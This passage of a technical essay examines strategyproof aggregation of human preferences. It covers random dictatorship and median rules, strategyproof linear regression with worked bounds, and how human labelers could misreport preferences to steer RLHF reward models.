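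Random dictatorship achieves the bound if nobody's utility is negative. Let $x_i$ be labeler $i$'s favourite answer, $u_i$ their utility and $W$ the total utility of all the labelers. The expected total is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}W(x_i)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}u_i(x_i)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{k}\max_x W(x).$$

The first step counts only the utility of the labeler the lottery draws. The last step holds because each labeler gets at least as much utility from their favourite answer as from the answer that is best for the group.

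The proof has a gap where it deals with chance. Kleine Buening and colleagues give every labeler a different favourite and the same second choice, so that a lottery over favourites never picks the shared answer. But they treat every unilateral rule as a dictatorship, and Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, point out that it need not be one. A rule that draws a labeler at random and tosses a coin between that person's top two answers is strategyproof, and it would pick the shared answer half the time. Putting the shared answer third, behind two personal favourites, defeats that rule, and with enough answers the same approach works against any rule that uses only rankings. Less is certain about rules that use both chance and the strength of people's preferences. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen prove only one limit for all of them, which is that none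 can guarantee 94% of the best welfare.

### Many labelers and few options

With a thousand labelers, a lottery's guarantee can fall to a thousandth only if there are more answers than labelers, so that each person can have a favourite that nobody else wants. If a thousand people choose among three finished models, many of them must share a favourite.

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen worked out what strategyproof rules can guarantee with many voters and three options. They scaled each voter's utilities from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best.

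| Rule | Guaranteed share of the best welfare |
|---|---|
| Pick an option at random | 33% |
| Draw one voter and pick their favourite | about 50% |
| Draw two options and hold a majority vote | about 50% |
| Best rule that uses only rankings | between 61.6% and 64.1% |
| Best rule that draws one voter and uses the strength of their preferences | more than 66% |

A fixed dictator could still leave a thousand people with a thousandth of the best possible welfare, so the lottery is a large improvement when there are few options.

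The guarantee shrinks as the number of options grows. For $m$ options, the best rule in the paper guarantees $0.37\,m^{-3/4}$ of the maximum welfare. Three times out of four, the rule picks an option uniformly at random. Otherwise, it draws a random voter and picks at random from that person's top $\sqrt{m}$ options. With 10,000 options, the guarantee is 0.037%. These results are therefore somewhat reassuring for a developer who lets people choose among a few models or settings, but they offer almost no reassurance to a developer training a chatbot with countless possible answers.

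### Which premises can give way

The impossibility depends on several premises, and each one that fails makes room for a different kind of rule.

The theorem assumes that people can rank the options in any order. This is unrealistic for the volume of a speaker, because someone who wants 8 will like 7 better than 3. Such preferences are *single-peaked*: each person has one ideal point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. They allow *median rules*, which are strategyproof, and with an odd number of people the median setting would also win a majority vote against any other. But a designer can't make preferences single-peaked by rejecting reports that don't fit, which, as Conitzer and Walsh note, would only force people with other preferences to lie. Fickinger and colleagues expect rewards for real tasks to have several peaks. For example, someone might want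 a robot to clean the whole kitchen or none of it, since a half-cleaned kitchen is no use for cooking.

Gibbard's chance theorem also assumes that nobody is indifferent between two options. If indifference is allowed, one possible rule is a *serial dictatorship*, in which a second person chooses among the options tied as the dictator's favorites. This rule is strategyproof and less wasteful than an ordinary dictatorship. It could help when labelers care about only a few topics, but the dictator still decides alone on the topics he or she cares about.

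The theorems also assume that people care only about which option wins. *Payment rules* can change that by charging each person for the harm their report does to the others. These rules can maximise social welfare exactly while keeping people honest, although Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real settings. Even without payments, lying may harm the liar, such as when a person must live with the results of a false demonstration. *Costly-report rules* rely on this harm, and Fickinger and colleagues show that any learning rule is safe if the harm is large enough.

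*Approximately strategyproof rules*, which limit how much anyone can gain by lying, can do much better than rules that guarantee honesty exactly. The mean of a thousand reports from 0 to 10 isn't a dictatorship or a duple, yet nobody can gain more than 0.01 by lying, because changing one report moves the mean by at most that much.

A designer can also settle for the weaker kind of incentive-compatible rule, which makes honesty best on average if the others are honest. The *revelation principle*, as Conitzer and Walsh explain it, makes such rules easier to find. If a rule produces good results when everyone tells their best lie, the designer can build those lies into a new rule that takes honest reports and produces the same results.

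### How rare are the bad cases?

The $1/k$ bound describes the worst case, as Kleine Buening and colleagues state in the abstract of the published version. Typical losses can be far smaller. If 70% of labelers value one answer at 1 and the other at 0, and the rest have the opposite values, the best choice gives an average utility of 0.7. Random dictatorship gives an expected average of $0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3=0.58$, or 83% of the best, however many labelers there are.

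Opportunities to lie may also be rare under ordinary rules, which would make a strategyproof rule less necessary. Several mathematicians have studied this by assuming that every combination of rankings is equally likely. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (the 2011 version) shows that if a rule is far from being a dictatorship or a duple, a random lie by a random voter succeeds with a probability that isn't negligible. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, consider $n$ voters and $q\ge4$ options, and rules that treat all the options alike. The share of cases in which somebody can gain by lying is at least

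$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{10^{4}\,n^{3}\,q^{30}},$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how far the rule is from the nearest dictatorship. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (2011) removes the requirement to treat options alike, and shows that it is enough to consider lies that reorder four neighbouring options in one person's ranking.

These results don't show that profitable lies are common. With 10 voters and 4 options, the formula guarantees only that they exist in some share of cases, and that minimum is below one in $10^{25}$. The true share may be much higher, but the proofs establish only that it can't shrink exponentially as voters and options are added. This weakens the hope that lies would be too hard to compute, since someone could find one by trying small random changes to a ranking. For Borda count, which pooled reward models approximate, Conitzer and Walsh describe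 a quick method that doesn't rely on chance. The voter puts the desired winner first, then fills each lower place with any option that can go there without beating the desired winner.

Opportunities to lie are easy to find in very small groups. Fickinger and colleagues consider three people who each vote for one of three options, with ties broken at random and each person's utilities adding up to 1. A person has some occasion to lie if their second choice is worth more than the average of the three options, which is the case for a third of all possible preferences. If the other two people each vote for a different one of the options that aren't this person's favorite, an honest vote produces a three-way tie, while a vote for the second choice makes it win.

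In large groups, one person can seldom gain by voting dishonestly. Suppose a supporter of a hopeless third option considers voting for the better of two leaders, and 1,000 other people vote for one leader or the other. The extra vote decides the result only if the leaders are tied. If the 1,000 people vote as if by tossing coins, this happens about 2.5% of the time. If each has a 55% chance of voting for the same leader, it happens about once in 6,000 times. Real opinions usually lean one way, so calculations that treat all rankings as equally likely probably exaggerate what one person can gain. However, a group that votes together can change the result even when the leaders are close but not tied.

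People may lie even when it makes no difference, and those lies still affect a learner's estimate of their preferences. Conitzer and Walsh describe an option that voters like very much but expect to lose. The voters choose something else to avoid wasting their votes, the option loses, and nobody learns how popular it was. A learner trained on those votes would underestimate the option's popularity when making its next decision.

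## How much accuracy does honesty cost when people report numbers?

The theorems that rule out fair strategyproof elections don't apply when people choose a number and have single-peaked preferences, meaning each person has an ideal value and likes other values less the further they are from it in either direction. Such a person may rank two values on opposite sides of the ideal in either order. Someone who wants a speaker's volume at 8 might prefer 6 to 11, or 11 to 6.

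### The median and its price

When three people want 2, 5 and 8, the median is 5, and it stays there even if the person who wants 8 reports 17. That person can move the median only by reporting less than 5, which takes it further from 8. The person who wants 2 can only push it up, and the person who wants 5 already has it.

In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin worked out every strategyproof rule of this kind that treats people alike. Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2018) explain in *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* that each rule adds $n+1$ fixed numbers, called phantoms, to the list of $n$ reports and takes the median. With three people, phantoms of $-\infty$, $-\infty$, $\infty$ and $\infty$ cancel out and leave the ordinary median. If the designer replaces the middle two with 4, the volume stays at 4 unless all three people want it louder or all three want it quieter, in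 which case it moves to the report closest to 4.

Moulin also proved that on a single scale every strategyproof rule is group-strategyproof. The flatmates could gain by lying together about their playlist only because the learner was setting three scales at once.

The median can be less accurate than the mean. Suppose half of the people want 0 and the other half want 1. The mean is 0.5, and its average squared error is 0.25. A strategyproof median has to pick one of the two middle reports, 0 or 1, and its average squared error is 0.5, twice as much. (The usual convention of averaging the two middle reports would bring back the reason to lie. If two people want 0 and 1, the second can report 2 and get exactly 1.)

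The median's squared error is at most twice the minimum, which the mean achieves, and no deterministic strategyproof rule guarantees a lower limit. The gap is often smaller. For wishes of 2, 3 and 10, the median's squared error is 32% above the mean's, and for 2, 5 and 8 the two are equal.

Whether the designer must give up accuracy to get honest reports depends on how accuracy is measured. The median minimises the total distance between the setting and people's wishes, so if utility falls in proportion to distance, the designer loses no accuracy by using it. Squared error counts one error of 4 as heavily as sixteen errors of 1, which makes sense when large errors do disproportionate harm.

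### Fitting a line to people's reports

Most learners have to predict different numbers for different people. Linear regression predicts each person's number as a weighted sum of their features, and least squares, the standard method, picks the weights that minimise the total squared error. Suppose everyone's features are public, and each person reports one number and wants the prediction for them to be close to their true number.

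*Strategic behavior in regressions* (Perote, Perote-Peña and Vorsatz, 2012) gives an example with eight people whose public incomes run from 2 to 16. Each has a private number called a contribution, and an authority fits a line that predicts contributions from incomes. The person with an income of 16 has a true contribution of 10, but least squares predicts 14.3 for them if everybody is honest. If this person reports 2.3 instead of 10, the prediction drops to 11.1. The lie also raises the line's total squared error, measured against the true contributions, by 27%.

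The lie works because, under least squares, the further a report is from the line, the harder it pulls, in proportion to the distance. Someone whose true value lies below the line can therefore pull harder by reporting an even lower value. If the learner minimises the total absolute error instead, a report pulls equally hard at any distance. In the example, that rule predicts 13.4 for the person with an income of 16. Any report below 13.4 leaves the line unchanged, and a report above 13.4 can only pull the prediction further from 10.

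Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia (2010), in *Incentive compatible regression learning*, proved that minimising absolute error is group-strategyproof if each person cares about a single prediction and the learner breaks ties in a suitable fixed way. They also showed that minimising squared error, or many other measures, isn't group-strategyproof. Chen and colleagues extended the positive result to rules that give people different weights or penalise extreme coefficients, as long as the weights and the convex penalty don't depend on people's reports.

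In the example with eight people, the absolute-error line has a squared error only about 5% above the minimum, so honesty reduces accuracy much less than the single lie did. But the loss is far larger in the worst case. Suppose a warehouse predicts how many coats each shop needs as a fixed number per thousand visitors. A department store has 99,000 visitors and needs 99 coats, while each of 100 kiosks has 1,000 visitors and needs none. Predicting zero for everyone gives a total absolute error of 99, and predicting one coat per thousand visitors gives 100. Minimizing absolute error therefore leaves the department store with no coats. The squared error is then 9,801, about 99 times the minimum.

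### The exact price

An *approximation ratio* compares a rule's result in the worst case with the best result possible if the learner knew everyone's true preferences. For squared error in regression, Chen and colleagues proved that minimizing absolute error has a ratio of at most $n$, the number of people, and that no strategyproof rule can guarantee a ratio below 2. *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, September 2026) closed the wide gap between these bounds.

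Their rule gives more weight to people whose predictions the model can change easily. A person's *leverage* $\tau_i$ is the amount by which their least-squares prediction would rise if they raised their report by 1. It depends only on public features, so nobody can change it by lying. If $y_i$ is a person's report, $x_i$ lists their features and $\beta$ lists the coefficients, the rule minimises

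$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sqrt{\tau_i}\,\big|y_i-x_i^{\top}\beta\big|.$$

The department store has a leverage of 0.99, and each kiosk has about 0.0001. The store's weight is therefore about 99 times a kiosk's. The rule predicts one coat per thousand visitors, and its squared error is 100, which is 1% above the minimum.

If the model has $d$ coefficients, counting any intercept, the rule's squared error is at most $d+1$ times the minimum, however many people report. According to the paper, the researchers proposed the weights and ChatGPT derived this guarantee.

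The proof treats everyone's errors as a single vector. Let $r^*$ be the errors under least squares and $r$ the errors under the weighted rule, so that $\|r\|^2$ is the weighted rule's total squared error. The model's possible predictions form a flat space with $d$ dimensions. Let $P$ be the projection onto that space, so that $Pr$ is the part of $r$ that different coefficients could remove.

1. No coefficients can change the rest of the errors, $r-Pr$, so this part is the same under both rules. Least squares leaves nothing else, so its squared length is $\|r^*\|^2$. By Pythagoras, $\|r\|^2=\|r^*\|^2+\|Pr\|^2$.
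2. Write $W(r)=\sum_i\sqrt{\tau_i}\,|r_i|$ for the quantity that the rule minimises. An error of 1 for person $i$ alone has a projection of length $\sqrt{\tau_i}$. The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, so $\|Pr\|\le W(r)$.
3. The rule makes $W$ as small as possible, so $W(r)\le W(r^*)$.
4. The leverages add up to $d$, so the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives $W(r^*)\le\sqrt{d}\,\|r^*\|$.

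Steps 2 to 4 show that $\|Pr\|^2\le d\,\|r^*\|^2$, and step 1 then gives

$$\|r\|^2\le(d+1)\,\|r^*\|^2.$$

With equal weights, the fourth step of the same argument would have $n$ in place of $d$, which is why the older guarantee got worse as more people reported.

Huang and colleagues prove that no deterministic (non-random) strategyproof rule can guarantee a factor smaller than $d+1$ for every set of features. In the hardest case, the predictions for $d+1$ people must add up to 0 but their true values add up to 1, so their errors must add up to 1. Least squares splits this error equally, for a total squared error of $1/(d+1)$. A rule that fits $d$ people perfectly and leaves the last one with an error of 1 has a total squared error of 1, which is $d+1$ times as much.

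These limits are for the worst case, and the error on ordinary data may be much smaller. For the eight people with incomes from 2 to 16, the model has two coefficients, so the squared error is guaranteed to be at most three times the minimum. The weighted rule picks the same line as plain absolute error, and that line's squared error is about 5% above the minimum.

### Lowering the price with a lottery

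A learner that uses chance can be more accurate if honesty only has to be each person's best strategy on average over the random outcomes. In the simplest case, where the learner chooses one number for everybody, it tosses a coin. On heads it uses the mean of the reports, and on tails it uses one person's report, picked at random.

Suppose the person who wants a volume of 8 again reports 17 while the others honestly report 2 and 5. On heads, the volume rises from 5 to 8, a gain of 3. On tails, the learner has a one in three chance of picking this person's report and setting the volume to 17 instead of 8, an average loss of 3. The two cancel, so the person gains nothing by lying. When half of the people want 0 and half want 1, the lottery's expected squared error is 1.5 times the minimum, while the median's is twice the minimum.

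For larger models, Huang and colleagues draw about half as many people as there are coefficients, favouring combinations of people with different features. They fit those people's reports exactly, then use whatever freedom remains to minimise everyone's squared error. A person in the draw can't improve on an exact fit, and the others have limited influence. The ratio is

$$2-\frac{1}{\lceil d/2\rceil+1},$$

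where $\lceil d/2\rceil$ is half of $d$, rounded up. This is also the best possible under the same conditions.

| Coefficients | Best deterministic rule | Best lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 11 | about 1.83 |

The lottery's ratio stays below 2 for a model of any size, but the lottery only keeps people honest if they want to minimise their expected absolute error. Someone who minds large errors more than proportionately can still gain by lying. In the coin-toss example, if the person who wants 8 cares about squared error, their best report is 10.25, because bringing 5 closer to 8 matters more to them than the small risk of a volume slightly too high. No lottery can improve on $d+1$ when everyone cares about squared error, but some lottery can for any other power of the error.

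The result also assumes that the coefficients can take any values. The learner must keep the outcome of the coin toss secret until everyone has reported, because anyone who knew the coin had come up heads would be playing the original game with the mean.

### Do people become more honest?

*Strategic behavior in regressions* (Perote, Perote-Pena and Vorsatz, 2015) compared least squares with a strategyproof rule in a laboratory experiment in Valencia. According to the 2012 working paper, 96 students played 48 rounds in fixed groups of eight. In each round, each player had a public income and a private contribution, which equalled the income plus a random amount with a standard deviation of 2. Players could report any contribution from 0 to 24. Their payoff was 5 minus the distance between their true contribution and the learner's prediction, with a minimum of 0.

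Half of the groups played under least squares. The others played under the *resistant line*, which uses the three lowest and the three highest incomes. In each set of three, the line passes through one report and leaves one above it and one below it. As with absolute error, moving a report further from the line on the same side doesn't change the line. Chen and colleagues later found a mistake in the original proof for a wider family of such rules, but showed that the resistant line itself is group-strategyproof.

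| | If all were honest | Least squares | Resistant line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of misreport | 0 | 2.79 | 1.32 |
| Average slope of the line | 1 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Average intercept | 0 | 1.45 | −0.10 |
| Average payoff per round | – | 2.91 | 3.26 |

The honest slope and intercept in the table are the values the researchers used to generate the contributions. Under least squares, the lies didn't cancel out, and the fitted line was too flat. Under the resistant line, the slope and intercept weren't significantly different from the true values, and players earned about 12% more.

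Still, players misreported by 1.32 on average under the resistant line, which gave them no reason to, and this hardly changed over 48 rounds. Many lies have no effect under this rule, so players who lied had little chance to learn that it was pointless. The instructions may also account for part of the gap between the rules, because those for least squares included two worked examples in which a player gained by misreporting.

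### Inflated requests at Zara

Papers on strategyproof regression often mention the fashion chain Zara. *Inventory Management of a Fast-Fashion Retail Network* (Caro and Gallien, 2007) describes how Zara's store managers used to order stock each week from a list of available articles, without seeing how many the warehouse held. Warehouse staff then cut the requests to fit the stock. The managers were rewarded mainly for their own stores' sales, and Caro and Gallien believed that they often asked for more than they needed as a result, especially when they expected a popular article to run short.

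Chen and colleagues write of "ample evidence" that managers manipulated a regression in this way. The working paper is more cautious. It reports the inflated requests only as its authors' belief, and it describes the old process, in which staff adjusted the numbers by hand. The new process used both past sales and managers' requests to forecast demand, so managers may still have had a reason to inflate their requests. *Zara Uses Operations Research to Reengineer Its Global Distribution Process* (Caro, Gallien and colleagues, 2010) estimates from a controlled field experiment that the new process increased sales by 3–4%. That figure covers the whole change, including a model that determined what to ship, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the inflated requests.

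A strategyproof regression might not have stopped the inflation. A manager who asks for 20 coats in the hope of receiving the 10 they need has single-peaked preferences, and would have no reason to exaggerate if the warehouse shipped exactly the forecast amount. But a manager who wants as many coats as possible has no peak at 10, and would exaggerate if that could raise the forecast. When coats are scarce, the warehouse also can't send every store its forecast amount, so sending more to one store leaves fewer for the others, which the regression model doesn't account for.

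### When one person supplies many numbers

The guarantees above cover people who report one number and care about one prediction, but a Zara manager requested many articles in several sizes. When a person reports several numbers, minimizing absolute error can reward lying. Suppose a learner picks a single brightness for a screen that Maya uses three days a week and Leo uses two. Maya wants 0, 0 and 10 on her days, and Leo wants 10 on both of his. If both are honest, the learner picks the median of the five reports, which is 10. If Maya reports 0 for all three days, the median drops to 0. Her total error falls from 20 to 10, and Leo's rises from 0 to 20.

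For some simple models, Dekel and colleagues found a rule that is approximately strategyproof in such cases and keeps the total absolute error within three times the minimum. They also give strong evidence that no rule without payments can offer comparable guarantees for more flexible models.

Their other example is a search company that trains its ranking on scores from hired raters. For the query "jaguar", an animal lover might give the car maker's website an unfairly low score to move pages about the cat up the list. A car enthusiast who expects this might give the same website an unfairly high one.

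## How close can RLHF come to rewarding honesty?

Taking the median keeps people honest when each person reports one number. But labelers who train a chatbot choose between answers that differ in many ways. Kleine Buening and colleagues adapted the median to this setting in an algorithm called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. Maximum likelihood estimates (MLEs) are the best-fitting values, which developers also look for when they fit an ordinary reward model.

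The first version of the paper, from March 2025, sets out the algorithm and its guarantees. The abstract of the version published at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, describes the same algorithm and the same kind of guarantee but criticizes existing methods more strongly. It says that one liar can cause "arbitrarily large" misalignment, while the earlier abstract referred to a "substantially misaligned" model.

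### A median for each feature

Suppose that answers differ in detail and humour, each on a scale from −1 to 1, and that a labeler's utility is a weighted sum of the two. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Estimate each labeler's weights separately, using only that labeler's comparisons.
2. Put a confidence set around each estimate. It contains all the weights that fit the labeler's choices reasonably well.
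3. Pick one set of weights from each labeler's confidence set and take the median for each feature. Doing this for every possible combination of picks gives a range of possible medians.
4. Judge each possible model by its lowest utility over that range, and choose the model for which this is highest.

The table shows three labelers' estimated weights.

| | Detail | Humour |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
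| Labeler 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Labeler 3 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Median | 0.3 | 0.1 |

If each estimate may be wrong by up to 0.2, the median for detail lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and the median for humour between −0.1 and 0.3. (The real confidence sets are ellipsoids, but separate margins make the arithmetic easier.) The algorithm sets detail to 1 but leaves humour at 0, because the median for humour might be negative. If extra comparisons cut the error to 0.05, the median for humour would certainly be positive, and the algorithm would set humour to 1 as well.

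Labeler 2 would like more humour but can't get it by exaggerating. A claimed weight of 6 would leave the median unchanged. Labeler 3, however, can gain 0.1 by claiming a humour weight of 0.5 instead of 0.1, which raises the lowest possible median to 0.3 and makes the model fully humorous. The lie works because the algorithm ignores preferences that it can't distinguish from zero. Once the error falls to 0.05, an honest report achieves the same result.

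### The most a labeler can gain

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the gain from lying is limited in general by the error in the estimates. With probability at least $1-\delta$, labeler $i$ can gain no more than

$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $k$ the number of labelers, $n$ the number of comparisons from each labeler, and $C$ a constant that the paper doesn't specify. To halve the limit, a developer needs about four times as many comparisons from each labeler. The number of labelers hardly matters, since it appears only inside a logarithm.

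The *coverage coefficient* $\kappa_i$ measures how well the labeler's comparisons test everything the model might do:

$$\kappa_i=\max_{\pi}\sqrt{v_\pi^\top\,\Sigma_i^{-1}\,v_\pi}.$$

For each possible model $\pi$, the vector $v_\pi$ lists the average features of its answers. The matrix $\Sigma_i$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over the labeler's comparisons, where $x$ lists the feature differences between the two answers being compared. If every pair differs by 1 in both detail and humour, and the two differences are unrelated, $\kappa_i$ is about 1.4. If only one pair in a hundred differs in humour, $\kappa_i$ is about 10, and the developer needs roughly 50 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

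Ordinary guarantees for RLHF only require comparisons that cover the best model's behaviour. This guarantee requires comparisons that cover every behaviour the model could have, because a lying labeler might steer it toward any of them. $\kappa_i$ depends on which pairs labelers see, not on which answers they choose, so they can't affect it by lying, provided the developer picks the pairs.

### What the median costs in welfare

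The algorithm's *welfare loss* is the average utility people would get from the best possible model minus what they get from the chosen one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it is at most

$$C_1\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}}\;+\;C_2\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The left-hand term is the loss from using a median instead of a mean, and the right-hand term is the loss from estimation errors. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants, and $\kappa^*$ measures how well a labeler's comparisons cover the best model alone, for the labeler whose comparisons cover it worst. The limit holds whether all labelers are honest or each follows a dominant strategy that involves some lying.

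The table shows how the guarantees change with more data, ignoring the logarithms.

| Change | Limit on gain from lying | Loss from the median | Loss from estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times the comparisons from each labeler | halves | same | halves |
| 4 times the labelers, same comparisons from each | same | halves | 4 times as large |
| 4 times the labelers, same total comparisons | doubles | halves | 8 times as large |
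| 4 times the labelers, 64 times the comparisons from each | an eighth | halves | halves |

Recruiting more labelers can therefore make the overall guarantee worse. Halving both losses takes 256 times as many comparisons in total. Even when 100 labelers have identical tastes, the guarantee for estimation is 1,000 times weaker than if the developer pooled all their comparisons in one fit. The guarantees are upper limits on the losses, so the real losses may be much smaller, but the March 2025 version reports no experiments that would show by how much.

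The loss from using the median shrinks only if the median approaches the mean as labelers are added. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that labelers' weights are random draws from a ball, and if the draws are spread evenly, the two converge. They may not converge if tastes are lopsided. If 60% of labelers give humour a weight of −0.1 and the other 40% give it a weight of 1, the mean is 0.34 and the median is −0.1, however many labelers there are. The algorithm would make the model as humourless as possible, although people would on average be better off with jokes.

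### When features compete

The guarantees assume that the average features the model can achieve fill a box, so that any level of detail is possible with any level of humour. If the estimates are also exact, the algorithm sets each feature to its maximum when the median weight on it is positive and to its minimum when that median is negative. With an odd number of labelers, this is a majority vote on each feature. A vote on humour doesn't affect detail, so nobody gains by voting dishonestly on either.

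A word limit is enough to violate the assumption. Suppose every answer has 100 words, and each word can go to facts or to reassurance. Using more words for one leaves fewer for the other, so the algorithm will fill the answer with whichever has the higher median weight.

| | Facts | Reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Labeler 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Labeler 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.6 |

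If everyone is honest, reassurance wins and labeler 1 gets a utility of 0.6. If labeler 1 claims not to care about reassurance, the median for reassurance drops to 0.2, facts win, and labeler 1 gets 0.8. Total utility falls from 1.7 to 1.6. More comparisons wouldn't help, because the example already assumes exact estimates.

The box assumption also lets the algorithm escape the $1/k$ limit on strategyproof rules. The proof of that limit gives each answer its own feature, so a model can produce more of one answer only by producing less of another. The box assumption excludes such cases. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend their results to tasks with several steps, but they need the same assumption about the average features across those steps. The assumption seems doubtful for chatbots, whose answers can't be both thorough and short. A developer could restrict the algorithm to features that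 vary independently, but this risks leaving out some that people care about.

### Voting on one question at a time

Wojtowicz and colleagues arrive at a similar kind of vote by a different route. In their model, an AI system answers each question by choosing between two given options. Let $\alpha_z$ be the difference in features between the options for question $z$, and $p_z$ the probability that the system picks the first one. The system's *impact* is

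$$\psi=\mathbb{E}_z\big[\alpha_z\,(p_z-\tfrac12)\big],$$

which is how far it shifts the average features compared with tossing a coin. If $\theta_n$ lists person $n$'s weights, that person's welfare, again compared with a coin toss, is

$$U_n=\theta_n^\top\psi.$$

Suppose a system's impact is 0.3 for detail and −0.1 for humour. Someone with weights of 1 and 2 gains 0.1 from it, and someone with weights of 1 and −1 gains 0.4. Each person gains equally from two systems with the same impact, even if the systems answer particular questions differently. The possible impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, and every point in it is the impact of some system. A designer can therefore choose how the system should affect people's welfare and then find a system with that impact.

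Wojtowicz and colleagues adapt a classic result to show that a rule is strategyproof exactly when it amounts to offering each person a menu of impacts and giving them their favourite. The menu may depend on what other people report, but not on what that person reports.

*Query-by-query voting* is one such rule. Each person's weights imply a preferred option for every question, and the rule counts these preferences as votes. An extra vote for an option never makes the system less likely to choose it, so an honest vote is best on each question. Honest votes are also best overall, because a person's welfare is an average over questions. Exaggerating how strongly they feel doesn't help people, because the rule counts only which option they prefer.

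The designer can let the majority decide each question or choose each option with probability equal to its share of the votes. The lottery has the same average effects as a random dictatorship and can be much less efficient than majority voting. If 80% of people prefer one option and everyone cares equally, a majority vote always chooses it, while the lottery chooses it 80% of the time and achieves 60% of the majority vote's welfare gain over a coin toss.

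Both versions depend on each question having only two options. With three or more, a person can again get a better result by voting for their second choice instead of their favorite, as happened with the colleagues who had to agree on a chatbot's style.

### The lottery's losses on real preferences

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated people's weights from four sets of real choices. They then calculated how much welfare a random dictatorship, with everyone equally likely to be drawn, would lose compared with the system that maximises total welfare. The majority's lead is the gap between the shares of people who favour each option, averaged over questions.

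| Dataset | What people chose between | Majority's average lead | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | patients who need a kidney | 66 points | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | chatbot answers | 60 points | 26.0% |
| 412 Food Rescue | recipients of donated food | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | whom to save in a traffic dilemma | 41 points | 41.8% |

The lottery loses more welfare where people disagree more. On the chatbot data, which covers 2,387 people, it keeps 74% of the best possible welfare, whereas a guarantee of $1/k$ would ensure only 0.04%. But losing a quarter of the welfare is a lot if few labelers would have lied. The calculation treats the estimated preferences as true, so it measures the loss from the lottery but not the loss that lying would have caused.

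Losses could be much larger with other preferences. Suppose nine people prefer short answers by 0.1 units of utility each, and a tenth prefers long answers by 1. Long answers give the group more total utility, but the lottery picks short ones 90% of the time, which is worse for the group than tossing a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that no random dictatorship can guarantee any fixed share of the best welfare in their setting. The earlier guarantee of $1/k$ doesn't apply because it holds only when nobody's utility is negative, and here anyone who would have preferred a coin toss has negative welfare. The four datasets don't contain such extreme cases. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agree about which features are good and differ in how much they care.

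In the chatbot data, the lottery, pooled RLHF and even the system that maximises total welfare each leave some people worse off than a coin toss would. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to set a minimum for each person's welfare, which in effect gives extra weight to those who would fall below it. They don't claim that this is strategyproof. One version makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. MaxMin-RLHF has the same aim, and it rewarded a labeler for pretending to be worse off.

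All these results assume that utility is a weighted sum of features. The researchers tested this assumption by adding squared features, which let each extra unit of something matter less than the last. If people's true utilities included these squared features, a system that ignored them would lose between 0.9% and 4.0% of the possible welfare, so this simplification seems to matter less than the choice of rule.

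### Is pooled RLHF manipulable or not?

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that labelers can manipulate RLHF methods, while Wojtowicz and colleagues show that pooled RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule as labelers become more decisive. Both results are correct, and Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove a version of the first.

In Wojtowicz and colleagues' setting, pooled RLHF acts on average like a randomly drawn labeler if the system faces the same mix of questions in training and in use. Suppose ten labelers each supply a tenth of the labels, and one of them prefers an answer by 1 unit of utility. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that labeler would honestly pick the answer 73% of the time. Picking it every time makes the system 2.7 percentage points more likely to give it, so the labeler gains 0.027 units. A labeler who prefers the answer by 5 units would honestly pick it 99.3% of the time.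 Picking it every time then makes the system only 0.07 percentage points more likely to give it, for a gain of about 0.003 units.

Someone whose choices are at all random can therefore always gain by claiming to feel more strongly, so pooled RLHF isn't strategyproof. But the gain vanishes as choices become less random. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the gap between RLHF and the random dictatorship shrinks exponentially as labelers' choices become less random. The rate depends on the question where each person is closest to indifferent, so a few near-ties make the guarantee much weaker.

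In this setting, exaggeration also pushes RLHF towards the strategyproof rule. The lie that helps a labeler most is to pick their preferred answer every time. If all labelers did this, their labels would be votes, and the system would choose each answer in proportion to its votes. The developer would lose the information about strength of preference that inconsistent choices provide.

The conflict is partly about what counts as a lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues define honesty by choice probabilities. Under this definition, someone who always picks the answer they like better is misreporting, though most people would call that labeler careful. They define it this way to avoid confusing strategy with correcting random mistakes after the fact.

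The more important difference is in what the developer deploys.

| | Kleine Buening and colleagues | Wojtowicz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed system | searches all possible behaviour for the highest estimated welfare | chooses between two given options, with the fitted probabilities |
| What labelers can misreport | the weights behind their choices on a fixed set of pairs | their weights; in the decisive limit, only which option they prefer |
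| What labelers value | the average utility of the system's behaviour | the same, compared with a coin toss |
| Data | a limited number of noisy comparisons | preferences known exactly, or unlimited labels |

A small change in the reports can change the whole behaviour of a system that searches for the highest total, which is how the football fan who claimed to care only about length could defeat ten people who cared about accuracy. If a system only reproduces the labelers' choice probabilities, each labeler controls only their own share of the result. Chatbot training is usually closer to the first kind of system, so we can infer little about a heavily optimised chatbot from the reassuring result, even if its labelers are decisive.

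### What a developer has to give up

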